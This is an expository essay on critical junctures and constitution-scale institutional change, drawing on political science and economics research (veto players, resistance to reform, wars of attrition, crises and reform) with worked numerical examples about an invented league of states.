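# Critical junctures in institutional design: when major renegotiation of governance becomes possible

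## What is a critical juncture, and what counts as constitution-scale change?

A critical juncture is a short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to set an institution's later course. Political scientists use the term to explain a recurring pattern in which the basic rules of a state or international body last for generations, often despite loud complaint, and then a fairly small group rewrites them within months. Delegates in Philadelphia drafted the United States Constitution in the summer of 1787. A three-week conference in 1944 produced the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund, and a two-month conference in 1945 produced that of the United Nations. The rules for advanced artificial intelligence are newer and less extensive, but we can also ask when, if ever, governments could renegotiate them on that scale.

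*Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's survey of the research, recounts Thomas Ertman's work on the British Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote and redistributed seats in the House of Commons. Ordinary people and members of the elite had called for parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times and more quietly in prosperity or national emergency. Change came only between 1827 and 1835, and Ertman attributes it to the decisions of a few politicians, above all Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Other scholars argue that pressure built continuously until it forced change. If Ertman is right, discontent does not explain the timing, because the demand for reform had existed for some eighty years before people in a position to act on it did so.

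### How the idea developed

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan brought the idea of critical junctures into comparative politics in 1967. They traced the Western European party systems of the 1960s back to three "crucial junctures" in each country's history and paid little attention to alternative outcomes. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, the framework chapter of Collier and Collier's 1991 book on labour movements in eight Latin American countries, turned the idea into a sequence. Existing conditions produce a social division or a crisis, which triggers the juncture, and the juncture leaves a legacy that eventually ends. James Mahoney, writing on Central America in 2002, made choice central to the definition. He defined a juncture as a point at which actors choose one of at least two available options, after which the choice becomes steadily harder to reverse.

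Some scholars think this gives choice too much weight. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argue that differences between countries before a juncture shape both the available options and the long-run result. Thad Dunning has a sensible answer, reported by Collier and Munck in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (2017), which is that researchers should use the historical record to find out how free the actors were, rather than settle the matter by definition.

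Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define critical junctures as "relatively short periods of time" with a "substantially heightened probability" that actors' choices will affect the outcome under study. This makes choice part of the definition, but in a way that can be checked against evidence.

"Short" means short relative to how long the effects last. A decade can count as a juncture if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes a year later. The episodes in Collier and Collier's book lasted between nine and twenty-three years, and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's "constitutional moments" last up to a decade. Absolute length also matters, because the longer an episode lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return or new ones to form while people are still deciding.

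The probability is heightened relative to the periods before and after the juncture. Before it, economic, cultural, ideological and organisational pressures leave even powerful people few feasible options. During the juncture those pressures relax, and afterwards the choice made limits what anyone can do. Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is Germany in January 1933, as reconstructed by the historian Henry Ashby Turner. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible that month, but that a military regime still was. About a dozen men, whom he judged free to follow their own preferences, decided the outcome in thirty days. A juncture therefore offers several options, but not unlimited ones, and a claim that one occurred depends on documents showing what the decision-makers could have done.

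The outcome under study has to belong to a named institution, such as a party, a court, a policy or a whole regime. Capoccia and Kelemen call this institution the unit of analysis. An upheaval can open one institution to change without affecting another, and an institution can reach a critical juncture while the country around it is calm. Calling an event a critical juncture is therefore not very informative unless the institution is named. The Great Depression, for example, can have been a critical juncture for some institutions and not for others. Mark Blyth, whose work Capoccia's survey covers, treats it as one for the economic institutions of Western democracies. Collier and Collier found that it did not directly contribute to the process they were studying, in which Latin American states legalised trade unions and tied them to parties.

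### Path dependence, and the power it can hide

Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to make later departures from it increasingly hard. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated it with an island where cars arrive all at once and no rule says which side of the road to use. Each driver does better on the side that most others have chosen. At first the traffic is mixed. Then accidents, such as a dog in the road or the placing of a traffic light, put one side ahead. Its advantage grows with every driver who joins it, which economists call increasing returns, until everyone drives on that side. This can happen even if no driver initially prefers either side, and a lone driver who later prefers the other side cannot switch to it.

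Capoccia and Kelemen accept the second half of this story, the lock-in, but object to the first, in which all the drivers on Arthur's island count equally and chance picks the winner. In politics, some people have far more influence than others, and they know that they are choosing. The history of the real rule of the road supports their objection. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests then carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. A model of many small accidents would leave out the role of military force in spreading the rule. The objection matters for understanding how basic rules change because it directs attention to who made the decisions, what they wanted and what they could impose on others.

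Path dependence is also weaker than the word "lock-in" suggests. Collier and Munck cite the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that a legacy survives step by step, so small risks at each step accumulate. If a rule has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each parliament, its chance of surviving twenty in a row is only about 36 per cent. Some stable patterns also don't depend on an early choice. Workers in Latin America's isolated mines and oilfields went on strike often for decades, and their isolation may account for much of that. Arthur Stinchcombe called this kind of factor a constant cause. If a constant cause disappears, the pattern should disappear too, whereas a path-dependent rule outlasts the circumstances that produced it.

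### How critical is a juncture?

Historians who disagree about which moment was decisive usually argue by emphasis. Capoccia and Kelemen propose two quantities that make the disagreement easier to locate. The *probability jump* is the rise in the likelihood of the outcome across the juncture, with more weight if the outcome ends up close to certain. The *temporal leverage* is the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself. They suggest one way to combine the two into a score, C:

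C = [(q − p) / (1 − ln q)] × ln(E / J)

Here p is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, q is its probability afterwards, J is the length of the juncture, E is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divisor equals 1 when the outcome is certain after the juncture and grows as q falls, so a juncture that leaves the outcome in doubt scores lower. The logarithm of the time ratio keeps a juncture from scoring highest simply because it happened long before the outcome.

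In an invented league of states, the outcome of interest is having a treasury that taxes citizens directly fifty years from now. A six-month convention raises the probability of this outcome from 0.1 to 0.6. The jump in probability is 0.5, and the divisor is 1 − ln 0.6, or about 1.51. The time ratio is 50 years / 0.5 years = 100, and its natural logarithm is about 4.61. The score is therefore 0.5 / 1.51 × 4.61, or about 1.52.

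| Episode | p | q | Juncture | Time to outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month convention | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 years | 50 years | 1.52 |
| Ten years of talks, same result | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 years | 50 years | 0.53 |
| One-day vote that saves the treasury at the end | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 day | 10 days | 0.11 |

The outcome is closer to certain after the late vote than it was after the convention, but the vote scores far lower because nearly all the movement toward that outcome had already happened.

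Nobody can observe these probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking, not as a way for historians to calculate scores. The formula counts the time until the outcome, but their German example compares one month, January 1933, with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted, which is the duration of the result. For basic rules, the duration of the result is the more useful measure, since we want to know how long a settlement (the set of basic rules that comes out of a renegotiation and that the parties accept as binding) continues to bind them. Any verdict on a recent settlement therefore has to stay provisional.

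### Crises, tipping points and ordinary change

Collier and Munck distinguish a crisis from a critical juncture, two terms often used interchangeably, with an example from Sidney Tarrow. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the juncture, if there was one, was the period of legal innovation in the United States that followed. The size of a shock does not reliably predict how much lasting change follows. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Introduction*, summarise Tarrow's comparison of the protests in France, Italy and the United States in and around 1968. The French protests were the most explosive but left the fewest lasting changes, because a conservative reaction reversed most of what they had achieved.

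A tipping point differs from a critical juncture in its cause. Suppose a pension fund pays out a little more than it takes in every year until it cannot meet its obligations and the trustees rewrite its rules. The change is sudden, but the pressure behind it built gradually, and no month's decisions mattered much more than those of the month before. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore exclude such cases.

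They also exclude some famous landmarks. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts ("direct effect") and that it prevails over conflicting national law ("supremacy"). Both doctrines were indispensable to what the European Union later became. But national courts and governments took until 1979 to accept them fully, and the court received cases steadily and had a lasting interest in its own authority. If it had not ruled this way in 1963 or 1964, it might well have done so later. A useful test of any supposed turning point is whether the same people would soon have had the same chance again.

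Ordinary policy change happens within the existing rules for making decisions. When a legislature raises a tax or a ministry tightens a licence condition, the procedure it used stays the same. Since a single policy can be a unit of analysis, even such a change may follow a critical juncture for that policy. The concept of a juncture therefore does not by itself distinguish the large renegotiations of 1787 or 1945. Scholars disagree about whether junctures have to be large at all, so size needs a separate definition.

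### What makes a change constitution-scale

Constitution-scale change alters the rules for who decides, by what vote, with what enforcement powers, and how those rules are amended. The rules for who decides cover which bodies have authority, over what, and how their members are chosen. The voting rule determines who can block a decision, which any member can do under unanimity but no single member can do under majority rule. Enforcement powers determine whether a body can compel compliance or only request it. The amendment rule sets how hard it is to change the other three, so changing it affects every later renegotiation.

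In the invented league, a vote by the members to double their contributions is ordinary policy, however much money is involved. A treaty that lets the league itself tax citizens, by majority vote and over the objection of any single member, alters the first three elements. If the treaty also lets three quarters of the members amend it, when amendments used to require all of them, it alters the fourth. A change to all four elements is clearly constitution-scale, but whether a change to only one qualifies is open to dispute.

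Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which came into force in 1958, is such a case. It allowed any national court hearing a dispute about European law to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret that law, and it required courts of final appeal to ask. It therefore changed who decides what European law means. It did not change the member governments' voting rules or the procedure for amending the treaty. It gave the European court no officers to enforce its rulings, although the national judges who asked the questions could apply the answers in their own courts. On its text, the article changes one of the four elements and slightly affects another, which is too little to count as constitution-scale.

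The Article 177 procedure brought the European court a flow of cases on which to build doctrine. It also gave national judges support in their domestic disputes and litigants a new way to press their claims, and each group helped the others by pursuing its own interests. Capoccia and Kelemen class the adoption of Article 177 as a critical juncture in the growth of a quasi-federal legal order, and they have a good case on the probability jump. The example fits less well with their objection to Arthur, because a low-level German customs official suggested the clause and the governments that signed it did not foresee its effects. That looks rather like one of Arthur's small accidents. The two definitions diverge in this case. A juncture can set off a development that ends in constitution-scale change decades later without anyone having agreed to change of that size, and agreed renegotiation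 is narrower and rarer.

### Why a juncture can end with the old rules

A critical juncture can end with the existing rules still in place. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that if several outcomes really were possible, the survival of those rules was one of them, and a period does not become less open because people ended up where they began. They call such a case a near miss: a juncture in which major change was possible and considered but the old rules survived. Looking for big changes and working back would miss these cases. Capoccia and Kelemen's formula allows for them by using the lowest probability *during* the juncture. Suppose the league's old treaty has a 0.9 chance of surviving when the convention opens, 0.4 at the height of the talks, and 0.9 again once the talks collapse. The probability is the same at the close as at the opening, but it has risen by 0.5 from its low point, which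 is the change their formula measures.

Looser constraints make new rules feasible, but people still have to write them and assemble a majority behind them. Hillel Soifer distinguishes permissive conditions, which make major change possible, from productive conditions, which determine what change, if any, occurs. Political actors may consider the alternatives and prefer the existing rules. They may all want change but disagree on what it should be, in which case the old rules usually continue by default. Or nobody may organise the people who would have supported a change. Capoccia's research on interwar Europe includes democracies whose leaders preserved the regime through a crisis, and he could identify the decisions that mattered only by comparing these cases with the democracies that fell.

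Collier and Munck's definition of a critical juncture excludes near misses: "no legacy, no critical juncture." This rule stops scholars from calling every tense period a turning point, but it also makes a juncture impossible to recognise until long afterwards. Specialists on Latin America still disagree about whether the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s have lasted long enough to qualify. The rule also discards evidence about what turns an opening into a new settlement, because researchers who study only successes cannot tell which of their features the failures lacked.

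The broader definition is better for that purpose, provided that the standard of proof for a near miss is high. The record should show that people with the power to adopt an alternative seriously considered it and narrowly rejected it, not just that a different outcome was imaginable.

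## Why do existing rules hold, and how can a crisis loosen them?

Old rules often survive even though most people living under them would be better off with new ones. One member may be able to block a change that all the others want. People may not know whether they would gain from a change, or they may agree on the remedy but fight over who should bear the burden. A crisis can weaken each of these obstacles in a different way, but some crises make them worse.

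### Veto players

A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change the existing rules. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the idea to compare political systems by their capacity to change policy. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a group, such as a party, which consents by a majority of its members. The basic model, as Ganghof and Schulze describe it in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, assumes that every veto player has one preferred outcome, has full information, and tries to bring the law as close as possible to that outcome. The proposals that every veto player prefers to the status quo make up the *winset*. If the winset is empty, the old rule stays. The larger the winset, the more likely change is.

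In an invented league of three states, Arden, Bray and Corran, all three must agree before the league can change how it raises money. Arden wants the league to have 40 million a year, Bray 60 million and Corran 100 million. The present treaty relies on voluntary payments, which bring in 50 million. Any increase is worse for Arden and any cut is worse for the other two, so the winset, the set of changes all three would accept, is empty.

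Then trade slumps, members fall behind on their payments, and the same treaty brings in only 30 million. Arden now prefers any figure between 30 and 50 to the current 30, because every figure in that range is closer to 40 than 30 is. Bray would accept anything from 30 to 90 and Corran anything from 30 to 170, so all three would accept any figure between 30 and 50.

| Revenue under the old treaty | Revenue all three would prefer | Width of the range |
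|---|---|---|
| 90 million | none | 0 |
| 50 million | none | 0 |
| 30 million | 30 to 50 million | 20 million |
| 10 million | 10 to 70 million | 60 million |

A fall from 90 to 50 million is the largest drop in the table, but it creates no room for renegotiation because Arden still has more than it wants. Below 40 million, every further million lost adds two million to the range. Whether a crisis makes renegotiation possible depends on how it affects the member that is easiest to satisfy, and even a very large shock may not affect that member at all. When more actors hold a veto, the crisis has to hurt more of them. Under the Articles of Confederation, for instance, all thirteen American states had to approve an amendment.

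Tsebelis, König and Debus (2010), in *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change*, say the framework rests on the actors' institutional power, their preferences and the location of the status quo. A crisis can alter any of these. The slump in the example moves the status quo, while an election or a coup can remove a veto player. Preferences can also shift in ways that leave less room for reform. If the slump also convinces Arden that the league should have only 15 million, the range in the last row shrinks to between 10 and 20 million.

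### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

The three states in the league know what each proposal would do for them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, dropped that assumption and showed that a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority. The voters in their model are rational, forward-looking and risk-neutral. They know exactly how many people will gain and how many will lose, but some don't know which group they will be in.

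Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), restated the argument with 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them 5 zlotys each and cost the other 49 one zloty each, for a net gain of 255 − 49 = 206 zlotys. If everyone knew their own result, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 therefore expects

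(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −39/51, or about −0.76 zlotys.

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers, but the uncertain voters have little reason to believe them, because once the reform is in force, 51 of the 100 voters are winners and can vote to stop paying. Holding the vote again would not help either, because rejecting a reform produces no new information and the same people would reject it next time. If voters adopt a reform that turns out badly for most of them, however, they find that out and can repeal it. The bias towards old rules depends on this chance to repeal, because uncertainty can also favour reform. In one of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, a reform benefits only 30 per cent of the population, but uncertainty leads everyone to expect a gain and vote for it.

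Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argued that adopted reforms are more likely to last than this implies, because people move into the activities that a reform favours and then vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik's own cases partly support his argument. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender.

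How bad would the status quo have to become before the 51 uncertain voters changed their minds? Fernandez and Rodrik do not calculate this, so the following step is an extension of their example. Suppose that a crisis costs every voter *d* zlotys for as long as the old policy remains, and that the reform would end it. An uncertain voter now compares an expected loss of 39/51 with a certain loss of *d*, and votes yes if

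*d* > 39/51, or about 0.76 zlotys.

A crisis that costs each voter 0.77 zlotys, or 77 zlotys in all, is therefore enough to pass a reform worth 206 zlotys. The crisis need not affect everyone, because a majority requires only two of the 51 to switch. But a loss that falls entirely on the 49 certain winners changes no votes, since they already support the reform. The reform must also end the crisis, because a loss that continues either way gives voters no reason to switch.

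A crisis can also turn voters against reform. Galasso, in *The Role of Political Partisanship During Economic Crises*, points out that a large crisis raises the cost of the status quo but also makes many people less sure of their own prospects, so they demand more protection. In the example, a slump might make it harder for the losers to find new work, so that each stands to lose 2 zlotys instead of 1. The uncertain voters then expect (10 − 98) / 51, or about −1.73 zlotys, from reform, and the crisis has to cost them more than twice as much as before for them to support it.

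### Waiting for the other side to pay

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) use three cases to argue that a shortage of ideas did not cause delays in economic stabilisation. Raymond Poincaré stabilised French public finances in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had proposed in 1924. Germany made several failed attempts before its successful stabilisation of November 1923, and some of them looked quite similar to it. The Israeli government had earlier rejected many parts of its July 1985 programme. In France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, the parties agreed that large deficits had to end, but the right wanted proportional income taxes and taxes on goods, while the left wanted levies on capital and steeper taxes on high incomes.

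Alesina and Drazen model the delay as a war of attrition. In the original version, from biology, two animals fight over a prize. Fighting harms both, and the first to give up loses the prize. In the political version, a government covers its deficit partly by borrowing and partly by damaging methods such as printing money. Two groups must settle who pays the taxes that would close the deficit, and the group that concedes pays more than half. Each group knows how much the inflation hurts it but not how much it hurts the other, so each has reason to hold out in case the other is about to concede. As time passes, each learns that its rival is tougher than it had hoped. A group concedes when what it would lose by waiting a moment longer equals the chance that the rival will concede in that moment, multiplied by what the group would gain from that concession.

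To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the tax bill is 100, and the group that concedes pays 70 while the other pays 30. Outlasting the rival then saves a group 40. If another month of inflation costs a group 4, it holds out as long as it thinks the rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of giving up that month. If worse inflation raises the monthly cost to 12, that chance has to be above 30 per cent, so the group gives up sooner. A more even split would also shorten the delay. With shares of 55 and 45, outlasting the rival saves only 10, so at the original monthly cost the chance has to be above 40 per cent. In the full model, too, a more uneven split means a longer expected delay, and so does anything that helps people adapt to instability.

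The agreement that ends the delay can favour one side. France stabilised in 1926 and Italy in 1922–24, after the right had consolidated its power, and the burden fell disproportionately on the working class. Rodrik objects that Alesina and Drazen take the split of costs as given, when the people who design a package can surely influence it. The criticism is fair, but his own work with Fernandez partly answers it, because people may not believe a promise to share the costs later.

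A crisis can leave people better off than a milder problem that drags on, if it leads the opposing sides to settle sooner. Drazen and Grilli (1993), in *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms*, developed this argument for very high inflation, which gives the two sides a reason to settle. For example, a stalemate that does 2 units of harm a month for 30 months does 60 in total, while one that does 10 a month but ends after three months does 30. The benefit comes entirely from the earlier settlement, so a crisis that fails to produce one only does harm. Drazen and Grilli also recognise that their argument depends on an even-handed policymaker, because one who favours a particular group could use the crisis to force through an outcome that suits that group.

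The argument implies that softening a crisis can delay reform. Indexation, for example, links payments such as wages to prices, which makes inflation easier to live with. In the 1990 version of their paper, Drazen and Grilli conclude that it raises inflation and delays reform but leaves expected welfare unchanged. Rodrik describes similar work by Alessandra Casella and Barry Eichengreen, in which the prospect of foreign aid leads groups to put off sacrifices until the money arrives.

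A crisis can also make it easier to pass reforms that have little to do with it. Rodrik measures the political difficulty of a reform by how much income it shifts between groups for each peso of overall gain. Using plausible figures for the other quantities, he calculates that removing a 50 per cent import tariff shifts five pesos for every peso gained. If a government combines the tariff cut with a programme that ends a severe inflation and raises everyone's income by 10 per cent, the ratio falls to well below one. Interest groups might prefer the anti-inflation programme alone, but the government decides what goes into the package. Rodrik thinks this may explain why Latin American governments overhauled their trade and industrial policies in the 1980s and early 1990s, even though he believes those policies did little to cause the debt crisis.

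### Do crises bring reform in practice?

In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Drazen and Easterly (2001) tested the claim using five measures of economic trouble: inflation, the black market premium (the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate), the current account deficit, the budget deficit and falling income per head. They compared what followed extreme episodes with what followed moderately bad ones. If crises had no effect, the countries in the most trouble should remain worse off than the other group. Extreme values tend to drift back towards normal, but that alone would narrow the gap between the groups, not reverse it.

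Drazen and Easterly found that countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and that the same was true of the black market premium. They found no similar evidence for large current account deficits, large budget deficits or shrinking incomes. Better performance is only indirect evidence of reform, because it doesn't show which policies changed.

Two other studies support the idea that a crisis has to be severe. Bruno and Easterly's *Inflation's Children* (1996) found that, among countries in external debt crises, those with high inflation reformed more and recovered better than those with low inflation. The low-inflation countries had also received more aid, which may have weakened their incentive to reform, broadly in line with Casella and Eichengreen's argument. Pitlik and Wirth, as summarised in Fidrmuc and Mayes's *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*,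 found that deep crises encouraged reform while moderate ones had little or no effect.

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) studied a large sample of countries, guided by the war of attrition model. Stabilisations were more likely in a crisis, but also at the start of a new government's term, under presidential systems or governments with large majorities, and where the executive faced fewer constraints. International Monetary Fund programmes had a weak effect at best. These results fit the veto-player model well, since a government with a large majority has fewer people to persuade.

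The evidence that crises lead to reform is much weaker for reforms other than stabilisation. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, in *Crises, What Crises?*, studied trade and labour-market liberalisation in more than 100 countries between 1950 and 2000. Their results varied by region and measure of crisis, but political crises generally mattered more than economic ones. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* likewise attributes reform to political crises and notes that the economic crisis that began in 2007 had so far not brought the reform that some expected.

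In *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) call the link between crises and reforms "unfounded in the data". They looked at liberalisation in trade, agriculture, network industries and finance. After a financial crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies, while autocracies reduced liberalisation in several sectors. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats try to please established economic interests because they fear losing power, whereas elected leaders face a polarised electorate and do nothing.

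These findings conflict less than they seem to. Extreme inflation hurts almost everyone, and governments know that ending it usually requires a smaller deficit. A banking crisis gives them a less clear reason to free markets, and a government that tightens regulation in response has still changed its policy, even though an index of liberalisation would record a step backwards. The evidence therefore best supports the narrow claim that extreme inflation makes stabilisation more likely, and only weakly supports the broader claim that crises bring reform.

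### Is the claim true by definition?

Rodrik doubts that the broader claim that crises lead to reform explains much, even where it holds. Reform becomes an issue only when people think current policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of failure, so to him reform after a crisis is no more surprising than "smoke following fire". Defenders of the claim can also explain away every exception by saying the crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, explained his president's failure to support his fiscal package this way.

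What counts as a crisis severe enough to prompt reform varies widely. Rodrik's figures put annual inflation just before stabilisation at 16 per cent in India, 159 per cent in Mexico and 23,455 per cent in Bolivia. He argues that we need to explain why South Korean politicians changed course at the slightest hint of trouble, while Brazilian politicians went to the brink of hyperinflation several times before acting.

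The best reply to the objection that the crisis hypothesis is circular is to define a crisis in advance, without reference to the reform, and then count the crises that produced no reform. Drazen and Easterly came close to doing this, and the hypothesis failed on three of their five measures, so it is not true by definition. The stronger claim that reform *requires* a crisis can also be tested, and it looks false. John Williamson and Stephan Haggard, whom Rodrik cites, list Australia, Colombia and Portugal as countries that reformed without one.

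The war of attrition model may also answer the question about South Korea and Brazil. Where wealth is fairly evenly spread and the government has a record of sharing costs, groups are less afraid of a one-sided burden and so have less reason to hold out. Around 1960, income and wealth were exceptionally equal in the East Asian economies that Rodrik examined. Researchers can measure equality without knowing whether a reform followed, so this explanation is not circular, though it has not yet been well tested. The objection still applies to anyone who decides that a crisis was severe only after seeing that the rules changed, which is an easy mistake to make with an event as famous as a constitutional convention.

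### From economic policy to basic rules

The statistical studies cover tariffs, deficits and labour markets. Constitution-scale change is too rare for the frequencies in these studies to be much of a guide. The mechanisms apply better, though with some important differences.

Ordinary reforms may need only a majority, while basic rules often need a larger majority or unanimity. In the example of the 100 voters, uncertainty about who will gain defeats the reform under majority rule, but it makes agreement easier if every voter has a veto. If all voters know their own result, each of the 49 losers blocks the reform until the crisis costs them more than 1 zloty. If 51 voters are uncertain, each accepts once the crisis costs them more than 0.76 zlotys. However, the crisis then has to reach all 51 uncertain voters, rather than the two needed for a majority, and any one of them who escapes it can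 keep the old rules in place.

The European Union's rules are hard to change because its members can amend its treaties only by unanimity. König and Finke (2007) point out that enlargement from 15 to 25 members, with less similar preferences, made it particularly unlikely that bargaining between governments could replace the Treaty of Nice. In 2002 the Union asked a Convention under the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing to draft a reform, but every member could still reject the proposal.

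Compensation is also harder to arrange for a state that gives up its veto than for a group that accepts higher taxes. The group can receive other benefits in return and still has its vote if the others stop providing them, but the state has given up its best means of holding the others to their promises. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The problem gets worse when power is already shifting between the parties.

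Parties with a wide winset still have to agree on one option within it. When the league's revenue falls to 10 million, Arden, Bray and Corran would all prefer any figure between 10 and 70 million, but they have to pick one and decide who will collect the money.

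## What has to be in place besides a crisis?

A slump may leave Arden, Bray and Corran all wanting a new treaty, but someone still has to bring the three governments together, choose a figure and draft the clauses. Researchers disagree about what else is needed for such an opening to produce new rules. The disagreement matters in practice because people can prepare some of the proposed conditions in advance, while others took centuries to form.

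### Permissive and productive conditions

Soifer (2009) explains in *What is a Critical Juncture?* that once permissive conditions have loosened the constraints on what people can do, productive conditions lead countries with the same opening to different results. These differences last only if something reinforces them after the juncture closes.

With neither permissive nor productive conditions, the old rules continue. With only permissive conditions, people miss an opportunity to change them, perhaps because nobody has an alternative that enough others will support. With only productive conditions, reformers have ideas and leaders but can make only the changes that existing constraints allow. New basic rules need both. *The Critical Juncture Concept’s Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* (Hogan, 2019) cites Matthias Matthijs for a similar view of economic policy, that without a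 crisis new ideas bring at most incremental change.

Permissive conditions also set a time limit. In the 2012 version of Soifer's paper, which Hogan quotes, a juncture starts when these conditions emerge and ends when they disappear. A reformer who brings a good plan after that faces the old constraints again.

A single event can both allow an outcome and set off the process that produces it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* calls these the event's permissive and productive roles. For instance, a government that defaults on its debts can no longer carry on as before, and lenders who attach conditions to a rescue push it in a particular direction.

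Hogan's main example, Mexico's change of economic policy in 1982, fits Soifer's distinction well. Since the 1940s, Mexican governments had followed a policy of import substitution, protecting domestic industry so that it could replace imports. The public finances broke down in the first half of the 1970s, and José López Portillo, who became president in 1976, had to consider spending cuts. Then oil discoveries brought in new money, and he increased spending instead. Arguably, a permissive condition had appeared and then disappeared before anyone used it.

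Oil prices fell in the early 1980s while interest rates rose, and on 13 August 1982 the government announced that it could not meet interest payments due within days. Output shrank by 4.2 per cent in 1983 and inflation reached almost 59 per cent. This time the governing party had a candidate with a different programme. Miguel de la Madrid, a fiscal conservative, won the presidency in 1982 and filled his cabinet with like-minded ministers. His first budget aimed to halve the deficit, and he later privatised public enterprises and opened the economy to trade and foreign investment.

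If de la Madrid and his allies had not agreed on a replacement, Hogan's framework would predict changes to the settings or instruments of policy, but not to its goals. He takes the reason from Jeffrey Legro, who argues that a society that cannot agree on new ideas may return to the old ones even after they have failed.

The two conditions are harder to separate in Mexico than this account implies. The outgoing government had already negotiated a rescue with the International Monetary Fund, and the United States was using debt relief to obtain market reforms. The crisis therefore partly determined which policy was adopted, as well as making change possible. Hogan also treats de la Madrid's nomination as a sign that the old ideas had collapsed, but it is equally a sign that new ones were replacing them. If we can recognise a productive condition only by the change that followed, it does not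 explain the change. The distinction is useful only if we look for signs of the productive condition that were visible beforehand.

Mexico is also an easier case than a constitutional convention. The same party stayed in power, and a president with a sympathetic cabinet could carry out much of the programme. Change on the scale of a new constitution usually needs the consent of people who will lose authority because of it.

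### What was there before the shock

Slater and Simmons look further back than Soifer. They define a critical antecedent as a condition that existed before the juncture and combined with events during it to make countries diverge. Earlier differences between countries do not count if they played no part in that process.

Collier and Munck's 2022 introduction summarises James Robinson's example of the colonisation of the Americas, which offered new wealth and power to Britain, Spain and Portugal. But Britain had a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal had absolutist ones, and indigenous peoples in some parts of the Americas lived more densely and were better organised than in others. Robinson uses these differences to explain why the colonies developed different institutions, and why North America and Spanish America later followed different economic paths. He traces the European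 differences back to the collapse of the Western Roman Empire, though one could go back further, since every antecedent has earlier antecedents.

David Collier's five-step template gives researchers agreed points at which to start and end their analysis. The table applies the template to Hogan's account of Mexico, which is not one of Collier's own examples.

| Step | What it covers | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
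| Antecedent conditions | Features of the economy, society and politics that limit later change | Protected industry, one dominant party, reliance on oil and foreign loans |
| Cleavage or shock | A deep social division or a sudden event | The debt crisis of August 1982 |
| Critical juncture | The episode of innovation itself | De la Madrid's programme |
| Aftermath | Opponents reverse the changes, or people come to accept them | Private business gains influence over economic policy |
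| Legacy | The arrangements that endure | An economy open to trade and foreign investment |

In 2017, Collier and Munck called the fourth step "mechanisms of production", meaning the process through which the legacy emerges. The newer label, "aftermath", makes it clearer that those who lost during the juncture may still undo the result.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, put more weight on timing. *Temporal Vulnerability and the Post-Disaster 'Window of Opportunity to Woo'*, a study of a North Carolina neighbourhood after Hurricane Floyd, summarises his argument. Problems, policies and politics run in separate streams, and when the three meet, people have a short time in which to attach a solution to a problem. Because the streams are separate, the solution need not have been designed for that problem. Suppose an official in Bray has argued for years that the league should tax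 citizens directly, mainly because she thinks it fairer. Then trade slumps, and an election in Arden brings in a government willing to listen. Her proposal becomes the answer to a revenue crisis she did not have in mind when she wrote it.

Research on disasters and public policy supports the idea that a shock is not enough on its own. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, argues that a shock changes policy only if it also affects other things, such as the resources of competing coalitions. Change is more likely when the shock is geographically close or closely related to the policy's weaknesses. *Pathways to policy integration* adds that such events may build support for change especially where coalitions already exist. These findings are about changes in policy, though, rather than changes in who has the power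 to make it.

None of these accounts treats a shock as enough by itself, but they differ over what else is needed. Slater and Simmons's account implies that a well-informed observer could often have predicted much of the divergence before the shock. Such a forecast would be much less reliable on Kingdon's account, because the result depends on which proposals and politicians happen to be available that year. The accounts also differ over whether a shock is necessary. Collier and Munck's 2017 article allows for a juncture without one, whereas Soifer requires some loosening of constraints. These positions are compatible if something less disruptive than a shock can loosen the constraints. Geoffrey Garrett and Peter Lange, whom Hogan cites, argue that a landslide election can do so by giving the winner an overwhelming mandate.

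### Prior structure or leaders' choices?

According to Capoccia, scholars who emphasise structure often do so because they think bargaining during a juncture is too particular to generalise about, so theory will advance faster by studying the conditions that came before. That may be a sound way to plan research, but it is not evidence that the bargaining had little effect.

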